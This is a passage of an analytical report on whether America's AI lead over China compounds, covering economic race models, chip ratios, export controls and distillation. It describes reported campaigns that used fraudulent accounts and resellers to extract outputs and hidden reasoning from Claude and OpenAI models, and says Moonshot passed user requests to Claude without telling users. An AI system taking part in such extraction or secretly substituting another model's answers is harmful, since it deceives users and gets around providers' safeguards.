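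The conditions under which a follower quits early are a poor match for AI. No patent stops the second company from selling a capable model, and a model that is six months behind can still be useful to a business or an army. A new training method can serve as the preliminary invention, and a follower might find it first. Developers can also hide unfinished models from each other, at least for a while. It is therefore unsurprising that DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept competing.

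A follower may stay in the race but make less effort than the leader. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) mainly models a race in which progress is uncertain and each side responds to the other. It found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Their earlier paper, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival.

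Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached a similar result for a race with two equally difficult stages. The firm that finishes the first stage spends more on research than its rival because it is closer to the prize. If the rival catches up, both spend more, since the former leader now has more to lose and its rival has more to gain. In the paper's simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its effort, and it was most likely to quit if the prize was small or the cost of staying in the race was high.

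American technology companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, as these models predict a leader would. But they also have more capital and easier access to chips, so the difference in spending isn't good evidence that being ahead makes them try harder. A finish line also matters in Grossman and Shapiro's explanation, and AI has no obvious one.

### When a leader pulls away

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found that ongoing competition between two firms tends to move in whichever direction increases their combined payoff, meaning their profits minus the cost of their efforts.

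An example with invented profits shows why. Suppose a clear leader earns 9 and its follower 1, but two firms that are level have to cut prices and earn 3 each. The leader would lose 6 if the follower caught up, while the follower would gain only 2. The leader therefore has more reason to work hard than the follower, and the gap tends to grow. Now suppose the leader earns 5, the follower 1 and two level firms 4 each. The leader would lose only 1 and the follower would gain 3, so the follower has more reason to work hard and the gap tends to shrink.

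Effort costs can work against this. Budd and colleagues found that the follower may work harder in some cases even when all the other forces favour the leader. Their result supports a conditional version of the compounding claim, in which a lead grows if the two firms' combined payoff is higher when they are far apart than when they are close. For AI companies, whether that condition holds depends partly on how much cheap Chinese models force American companies to cut prices. For governments that see every gain by the other side as an equal loss to themselves, the combined payoff never changes, so this reason for a lead to grow disappears.

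Cabral (2000) argues in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* that a lead can still grow in that case. Each side in his model has a fixed research budget and must choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, which suits the leader. The follower can catch up only if their results differ, so it is more likely than the leader to choose the less promising line. On average, it then falls further behind.

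In its main form, this result requires the leader to be well ahead and the two lines to be almost equally promising. If one line is much better, both sides choose it. Cabral also suspects that a follower would do better if it could see the leader's choice before making its own, as Chinese developers often can by studying American products and published research. He expects races with more than two competitors to be more complicated, and both countries have several AI companies.

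Evidence from real industries favors the leader less than many of these models do. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that makers of computer disk drives innovated more when they trailed the leader. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) examined why established firms in the same industry innovated more slowly than new ones. One possible reason is that a new product takes sales from a firm's existing products, although the fear that a rival will introduce it first gives the firm a reason to move faster.

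A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI like disk drives*, discusses whether AI companies have incentives similar to those of disk drive makers. The comparison looks reasonable among American companies. Of the 17 models that took first place on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, nine came from a different company than the model they replaced. The comparison is less convincing between countries, because an American company that falls behind can buy the same chips as the leader, while a Chinese company often can't.

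### Two leads that ended

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design, and the bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists also knew by then that such a weapon worked.

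In terms of the equation, catch-up was strong and feedback was weak, since owning an atomic bomb did little to help scientists design the next one. Yet the gap in weapons kept growing after the monopoly ended. The United States had roughly 200 warheads in 1949 and more than 2,000 by 1955, when the Soviet Union had about 200. American industry explains this better than compounding does. The Soviet lag in technology, however, shrank from about four years for the first atomic bomb to three for the first full two-stage hydrogen bomb.

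Intel's lead in chipmaking was much more self-reinforcing. For decades its advanced factories made better processors, and the profits helped pay for the next generation of factories. In 2012 it brought a new type of transistor to market, about three years before TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. Then Intel tried to shrink its circuits too much in one step. The new process, due around 2016, didn't reach large-scale production until 2019, a year after TSMC began mass-producing chips with a comparable one.

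By then feedback was helping TSMC, because huge orders from Apple and other phone makers helped pay for its new factories and gave its engineers more practice. Each generation of chips was also a new stage that the follower could reach first, as in the second model by Fudenberg and colleagues. The case shows that a follower can overtake a leader even when feedback is strong, but not that such leads are always short, since TSMC has stayed ahead ever since.

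The Soviet Union caught up by copying, while TSMC overtook Intel through its own work and Intel's mistake. But TSMC could buy the world's most advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so to overtake the Americans soon, a Chinese developer would probably need a better way to train models on worse or fewer chips.

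## How a chip advantage becomes a model advantage

In late 2026 the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Based on computing power alone, the researchers it cites would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones, twice the lag that testers measure. Whether the US lead compounds depends on how Chinese developers make up the difference.

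### Training, experiments and users

AI companies use their chips to train new models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to run existing models for users. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a company with a very popular chatbot needs a lot of chips before it has any to spare for research.

Experiments matter most to the claim that a lead compounds. A researcher with an idea for a more efficient training method might train two small models, one with the new method and one without, then repeat the comparison with larger models, because many ideas that help a small model make no difference to a large one. A company with ten times as many chips can test more ideas at once, and at closer to full size. AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, thinks that chips limit research more than staff do. It points out that OpenAI spends six times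 as much on compute as on labour, though this is weaker evidence if much of the compute serves customers.

An advantage in chips could compound because experiments can lead to more efficient training methods. If a new method halves the computing power needed for training, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and some of those will lead to further improvements. But discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and rivals soon hear about new methods. AI Futures Project says that companies constantly take each other's methods by reading published papers, questioning each other's models and hiring each other's researchers. It thinks these leaks keep the leading American and Chinese developers no more than about a year apart. In the equation from "When a lead grows, holds or closes", extra chips raise the growth difference, the loop through experiments raises feedback,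 and leaks raise catch-up.

### How many more chips America has

AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, a five-fold advantage. Epoch AI's dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers gave a similar split, although it covered only a small part of the world's total. Later estimates of the advantage are higher, but Anthropic and 80,000 Hours took theirs from other researchers.

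| Date | Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in each country | 5-fold |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Compute available in future if Washington tightens controls | 11-fold |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | AI computing power in use | 16-fold |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Production of AI computing power | 50-fold |

These estimates come from different methods, so the advantage didn't necessarily triple between 2024 and 2026. The 11-fold figure is for a future with tighter controls, yet it is lower than the 16-fold figure, which is for a time when tighter controls had barely begun. Either one figure is wrong or they count different chips. Analysts have to decide, for example, whether to include in China's total the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, and they can only guess how many chips smugglers have brought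 into China.

The production figure is so much higher because China uses many chips it didn't make. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If China had only the other third, a 16-fold American advantage would become 48-fold, close to the ratio in production.

### What a single company can use

A country's chips don't all go into one model. AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the company with the most compute, has about 15 per cent of the world's total, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. Google therefore has about 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek, a ratio three times that between the US and China in the same source.

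A government could reduce that disadvantage by pooling chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute, or 10 per cent of the world's, into a single national effort, while the largest American project has 15 to 20 per cent. The American project has at most twice as much compute, so the scenario puts China only three to six months behind. China hasn't publicly done anything like this. In late 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot were still finding their own chips, and a national project would have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers.

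American companies have more users to serve, while a Chinese developer that publishes its weights lets other companies do much of the serving. Kimi K3, one such model, is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese developers may therefore have a larger share of their own chips free for training and experiments. Companies don't publish how they divide their chips, so outsiders can't tell how much this narrows the gap.

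### How many months the chips are worth

A short calculation converts a compute advantage into a lag. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose that training compute grows five-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the chips needs ten-fold growth to reach the leader's present level, which takes about ten months. In general:

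lag in years = log(compute advantage) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If algorithms improve six-fold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and the same advantage equals only about eight months of growth. Both rates of algorithmic improvement are assumptions, and nobody knows the true rate precisely.

| Compute advantage | Lag if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Lag if algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
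|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5-fold | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 10 months |
| 50-fold | 17 months | 14 months |

Each doubling of the chip advantage adds only two or three months to the expected lag, so even a large error in counting chips changes the estimate fairly little. A 16-fold advantage should produce a lag of 10 to 12 months, slightly less than the 13 months 80,000 Hours reports. The measured lag in late 2026 was six or seven months, about what an American advantage of only four- or five-fold would produce.

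The formula also shows that a fixed advantage in chips produces a fixed lag. Chips make the lag grow only if that advantage rises or the leader keeps its better algorithms to itself. If the American advantage rose from fivefold in 2024 to 16-fold in late 2026, the lag should have grown by four or five months. The measurements show no clear increase of that size, so either the advantage rose less than these estimates suggest or Chinese developers became better at making up for having fewer chips.

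Distillation probably explains part of the difference between the expected and measured lags ("What distillation of American models contributes"). How companies divide their chips may explain another part, as may timing, since a model released in late 2026 was built with the chips its developer had months earlier. The tests may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models. The LessWrong analysis found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, which is the lag a ten-fold advantage would produce.

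The calculation assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. If each American improvement took six months to reach China, a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of more than 12 months instead of 10, and the short measured lag would be even harder to explain. New methods therefore seem to reach Chinese developers quickly, unless their own researchers are finding equally good ones.

The lead would compound through experiments only if new methods spread much more slowly than they do now. Suppose the leader's extra experiments improve its algorithms four-fold a year, the follower's own work improves them three-fold, and none of the leader's methods reach the follower. If the leader has ten times the chips and training compute grows five-fold a year in both countries, the follower's lag grows from about 9 months to 11.5 in two years. If the follower copies every improvement immediately,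 the lag stays at about 9 months.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The 2023 rule also banned companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But it didn't specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

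Other controls limit what China can manufacture. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In December 2024 the United States banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also added new controls on chipmaking equipment.

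In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could receive. In May, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it instead told suppliers to watch for military uses when a data centre trained models for Chinese companies, but ordinary commercial training could continue.

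The administration also changed its mind about selling chips directly. Nvidia had designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the controls. Washington restricted it in April 2025 but let Nvidia resume sales that summer. By August, Beijing was warning Chinese companies to avoid the H20 because of concerns about security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

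The H200, a much better chip, followed a similar course. Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would deny licenses to export such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review. Under the new policy, a company can ship China at most half as much of a product as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must prevent prohibited users from getting remote access. This time Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese companies then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just under the limits in the export rules.

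### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers have taken other chips into China. One network relabelled top Nvidia AI chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Anthropic notes a larger case, in which federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Enforcement can work quickly. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

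Chinese companies got more computing power from renting chips than from smuggling them, and until November 2026 renting appeared to be legal. Tencent agreed to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance ran a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented computing power was in South-East Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

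Chinese companies had so many ways around the controls that the main effect was to make computing more expensive for them. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls raised the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these differences would give American companies 6.4 times as much new compute. In the earlier calculation, with algorithms improving three-fold a year, the higher price accounts for only about two months of lag and the lower spending for about six. The two-month figure probably understates the effect of the controls, since companies that can't buy chips also spend less on them.

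### Chips made in China

One analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output in 2026, measured by total processing power, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's and forecasts 2 per cent for 2027. Huawei could make more chips each year and still lose ground, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so Nvidia's output is only part of the American supply.

Huawei designs its own chips but has struggled to find anyone who can make enough of them. AI Futures Project considers its chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but says they relied on silicon wafers from TSMC, which the controls restrict. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC is trying to replace TSMC without ASML's best machines, but fewer of its chips work, and the working ones perform worse. One recent Huawei system needed about twice as much silicon and twice as much memory as Nvidia's to do the same work, even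 with TSMC's wafers.

Memory is also scarce. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin chip, and that memory is about a fifth as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. At low precision, the Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion calculations a second and the Nvidia chip between 35 and 50 quadrillion. A Chinese company could make up for the slower chips by using about 20 of them for each Nvidia one, but Huawei would then need even more memory.

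Huawei also has to show that its systems are reliable enough for long training runs. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai have since been working with Huawei on better systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can handle such runs at close to Western performance. For now, leading Chinese developers need Nvidia chips for the most demanding part of training, according to a *Financial Times* report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

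### The rule on renting chips abroad

On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective four days later, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the chip controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 750 H100 chips or, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, about 330 newer ones. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, the usual number of chips, they had about three times the limit.

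Some ways around the limit are already closed. The rule counts data centres that share work as one and applies to access through an intermediary, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It can also cover chips already in use if a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company. Suppliers need a separate licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the US.

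The rule's strength will depend partly on how officials apply it. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS said on 1 December that it would review their requests case by case. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it now argues that the 2023 rule already banned this kind of renting. It had also asked Congress for a law giving it more authority. The House passed one in January by 369 to 22, but the Senate had not done so by the time of the new rule.

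Nvidia reacted quickly, telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Bankers stopped about $500 million in credit for a Singapore company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. The Commerce Department also put Megaspeed, which had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, on a list of firms that need a licence to buy controlled American goods, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

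### The first signs of an effect

Z.ai's delay to GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, is the best-known sign that Chinese developers are in trouble, but the rental rule probably didn't cause it. The rule took effect only in the month Z.ai had planned to release the model, and existing operators had another 90 days to comply. An unnamed source in the Reuters report, published by The Business Times, partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation for the delay, and expected the rule to delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion.

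Moonshot depends more on rented chips and has preferred to rent them abroad. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. It has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. If each new model is four months behind American ones when it comes out, and falls further behind until the next release, the lag averages seven months with a release every six months and ten months with a release once a year. Another Chinese company could release a better model in between, so China's overall lag might grow less.

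Idle chips in Asia are another sign. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, originally a Bloomberg story, reports that data centres built for Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to Americans. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though it was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. The figures come from a start-up building an exchange for computing power, whose chief executive said the price had already begun to fall in October, before the rule. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia's chips.

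If American companies rent those chips, US compute rises while China's falls. Suppose the United States has 16 units of compute and China has 1, with a fifth of China's on rented chips. If American companies take over those chips, the ratio of US to Chinese compute rises from 16 to about 20, which adds roughly one month to the expected lag. China would have to lose about three-quarters of its compute for the lag to grow by six months.

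Better evidence should be available by the summer of 2027. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If the rule works, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind both DeepSeek and the American developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects safeguards against distillation to slow minor releases first, because developers use data from other models mainly in the later stages of training, while limits on renting should slow the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If minor updates arrive on time but flagship models are late, a chip shortage is the more likely cause.

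### Whether the controls help China in the end

Critics say the controls push Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and to build their own. *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, cites Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which cost 13 per cent as much as DeepSeek's model and needed only eight H20 chips to run. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so this is weak evidence that Z.ai could train a frontier model without American chips.

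*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers more systematic evidence. It counts how often developers copied public software projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy decisions, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save compute, such as compressing models. Both changes fit the critics' argument, but Chinese interest in open models was growing anyway, and the paper doesn't show that the controls caused either change or made Chinese models more capable.

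Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of chips but can't replace them, and that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. This argument is stronger because Chinese companies publish their work. If a Chinese developer finds a method that doubles efficiency and keeps it secret, it makes up about three months of lag by the earlier calculation. If it publishes the method, American companies can use it on many more chips, and the ratio between the two sides stays the same. DeepSeek's success also depended partly on hardware. AI Futures Project cites a later estimate that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion, far more than the $6 million in early reports, and says the company bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect.

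The argument that export controls push China toward self-sufficiency is harder to dismiss. Anthropic points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chipmaking before the controls, but Chan thinks they greatly accelerated the effort. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in the sales, has argued that selling China more chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed it, which is evidence against his view. China has seen the United States cut off supplies, so it is unlikely to give up on its own chips just because some American ones are on sale again.

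### If the decisive years come in the 2030s

AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when it thinks AI will begin to improve itself very rapidly. If so, China won't have enough of its own chips in time, and any boost that export controls give to Chinese chipmaking will come too late to matter. If enforcement is weak, AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, and it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. It estimates that strict enforcement, including on equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s and preserve a strong American lead until at least 2035. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s.

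Which controls matter most also depends on when the decisive years come. Even if a country's compute only triples each year, its compute in 2027 will be less than half a per cent of its compute in 2032. Stopping China from renting Nvidia chips in 2027 would therefore have little direct effect on its compute five years later, while any chip industry China built in response would remain. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory last longer because they limit how many chips China can make each year. A government that expects the decisive years to come in the 2030s has more reason to restrict ASML's machines than Nvidia's chips, and less reason to count a few months' delay to GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 as a success.

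## What distillation of American models contributes

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, yet their models are only about half as far behind as the shortage alone would suggest. American officials and companies attribute much of the difference to distillation. They have published considerable evidence that Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale, but much less about how far it improves the Chinese models.

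### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a weaker model, called the student, learns from a stronger one, called the teacher. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 95 per cent, "Sydney" 4 per cent and "banana" almost nothing. An ordinary training text contains only "Canberra". From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

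For each word, the developer adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers every word the models know. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

A company can get full output probabilities from its own models or from an open-weight one, but a paid interface usually returns only finished text. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) saw no evidence that Chinese companies were getting full probabilities from closed American models.

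The second form needs only text. The developer sends the teacher many problems, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, because it contains the method as well as the result. American companies usually hide the full trace and show customers a summary.

In the third form, the teacher grades the student's attempts at a task, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This helps with work that a computer can't check, such as an essay. It also works through a paid interface, since grades are text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers this way. A teacher can also write the practice tasks.

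### Why a copier still needs chips

Distillation mainly saves a developer the work of producing training data and running experiments. Without it, a developer that wanted to teach a model difficult programming would have to pay experts for solutions or let the model try until it found some. Its researchers would also have to find out which examples and style of reasoning work best. A strong model's answers already contain the results of that work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is reuse, since a Chinese team can keep an American model's answer to a hard question and train on it repeatedly (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

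But the student must already be a capable model, and pre-training one takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek's V3 needed 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the widely quoted figure for what DeepSeek spent on training. The developer also needs chips to train the student on the teacher's answers, and still more for reinforcement learning.

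Copying can greatly reduce the computing power that last stage needs. Suppose a student model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts, the chance that any succeeds is below 2 per cent, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. If it first learns enough from a teacher model to succeed once in ten attempts, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Distillation and chips are therefore partial substitutes, but a developer still needs both.

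### Ordinary practice and breach of terms

Every large AI company distils its own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many also distil their competitors' models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the American companies' industry body, separates "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation, which use the same training method but differ in whether the model's owner gave permission.

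OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese developers get around these limits mainly through resellers, which open many accounts under false identities and mix the developers' requests with those of other customers.

Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime. Sokhansanj argues that copyright doesn't protect text written by an AI model, and that an answer any customer can buy is hardly a trade secret. He thinks American computer crime law offers a better case, at least against companies that return under false names after a provider has cut them off. He would see the matter differently if copiers had obtained full hidden reasoning traces, but he knew of no evidence of this when he wrote in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that copiers did obtain them.

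### What the Americans allege

OpenAI first said in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, that it had seen signs of distillation from its models. In February 2026, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect outputs from American models and used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. They appeared in February 2026, in a June letter to two senators that Tom's Hardware reported, and in the company's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In these figures, an exchange is one request and Claude's response to it.

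| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
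| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap and can't be added together. The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba's spring campaign used almost 25,000. Anthropic traced them to particular companies through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, tips from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

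These counts are a poor guide to how much each company learned. Z.ai sent most of its requests to clean up text it had already collected, and one long programming session may be worth more than thousands of short answers. The counts also cover different lengths of time, from two weeks to three months.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and that its customers thought Kimi had answered them. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been measuring Claude. CAISI avoids this problem because it runs the published weights itself.

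The government adopted the companies' case in 2026. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the summer he accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5.

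On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure left out the cost of the data it had distilled. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

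The advisory and Anthropic's report differ somewhat on Kimi K3. The agencies accused Moonshot of extracting "significant" data from Fable 5 for the model, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Anthropic says Moonshot took its data mostly from Claude Opus, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have entered only the last few weeks of K3's training. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out.

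On 30 September, OpenAI said that people linked to Moonshot had been behind a core part of a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and that more than 15,000 users had engaged in related activity. Google also published a warning about such campaigns in 2026.

### The replies, and evidence from other people

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and later described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on Chinese AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Moonshot has denied that it builds its models through distillation. In July, Chinese regulators told American officials in Chengdu that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to an American official who spoke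 to Reuters.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the companies they accuse and want stricter rules against them. Caixin Global names the same two companies as the main supporters of the government's investigation, so the advisory isn't a fully independent source. Only the American companies can see the traffic on their systems, so outsiders can't check their counts.

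Reuters found evidence of Chinese distillation of American models in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. They describe researchers who use American models to answer questions and write code, companies that sell software to automate distillation, and officials who encourage it as a way to bring cheap AI into factories. The documents make a blanket denial hard to believe, but they are less useful for explaining how a particular frontier model became good, since much of this work concerns small models for industry.

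"Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers, some of them from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute, looked for traces of copying in the models themselves. Using 90 questions, the researchers gave open-weight models the first few words of an American model's hidden reasoning and compared how the models continued. For some questions, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and an American open-weight model, Inkling, showed no such similarity to Claude. The paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack.

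The researchers warned that their results "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could have picked up some of Claude's habits from text that others had posted online or sold. But the contrast with DeepSeek's model weakens that explanation, because habits that were widespread online should have turned up there too. The results are probably the best independent evidence against Moonshot, but they show only that K3 reasons like the American models on some questions, not how much any distillation improved it.

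### How much it adds

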